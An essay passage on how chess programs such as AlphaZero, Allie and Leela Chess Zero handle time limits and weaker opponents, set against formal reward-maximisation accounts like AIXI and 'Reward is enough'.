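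### The clock and the opponent

Tournament chess players must also manage their time. Each might have 90 minutes for the first 40 moves, to divide as they like, and a player who runs out usually loses. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, each program had one minute per move and couldn't carry unused time over to later moves. AlphaZero's input doesn't include a clock.

Suppose a player is short of time and has a slight advantage. A quick move keeps the advantage 70 per cent of the time and leaves enough time to win from there in 80 per cent of those cases, so the probability of keeping the advantage and winning is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Thinking for longer raises the chance of keeping the advantage to 90 per cent but lowers the chance of winning from there to 60 per cent, which reduces the overall probability to 0.54. The quick move is slightly better, although it is more likely to be a mistake.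 The player wouldn't face this choice if each move took a fixed minute.

Players can also think during the opponent's turn. If the opponent takes two minutes and the player guesses the reply correctly half the time, the player gains an average of one minute of useful thought per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues disabled thinking during the opponent's turn for all the programs. AIXI would gain nothing from this extra time, because its calculations take no time.

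A reward-maximisation problem can represent these features, since the observation can include the clock. "Reward is enough" assumes that the world continues while the agent computes, and gives the example of a lion that attacks while its prey is still deciding whether to run. The features are missing from Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't count the agent's computation, and from the way researchers set up the AlphaZero match.

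*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that takes account of time. Allie learned from records of human games to predict people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. It searches for longer in positions where a person would think for longer. This shows that a program can learn to use its time sensibly, but Allie learned to do so by imitation, so it doesn't show that a reward for winning would produce the same behaviour.

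The last feature is choosing a move to suit the opponent. Suppose a safe move leads to a certain draw, worth 0. A trap wins if the opponent falls for it, which happens with probability e, and loses otherwise. Its expected value is e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1, so the trap is better against anyone who falls for it more than half the time. Minimax always chooses the draw, because it evaluates each move against the best reply. AlphaZero trains against itself, so its values are also based on play against an opponent about as strong as it is.

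The formal definition does better here than the programs because it treats the opponent as part of the environment, so an agent that plays the same person many times can learn that person's weaknesses. Hutter expected AIXI to do this and to depart from minimax when that would earn more reward. Silver and colleagues likewise note that maximising reward can beat the equilibrium strategies of game theory by exploiting other agents' mistakes.

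Leela Chess Zero's developers put this into practice in 2023 by adding a setting called "contempt", which makes the engine choose moves on the assumption that its opponent is weaker. They later trained versions that start the game without one of their knights, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games. Such a start is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so minimax would rate every move as equally bad. Expected reward against a fallible opponent still favours some moves over others, which makes these games unusually clear support for the reward-based account of good play.

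People also adapt to an opponent for reasons other than winning. MacIntyre's adult chooses moves that give the child a difficult but fair chance, and a program rewarded for winning would never learn to do that. Allie comes close to doing it by matching human play. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 rating points. A designer could reward a program for close games, but would first have to decide that a close game was what the other player needed.
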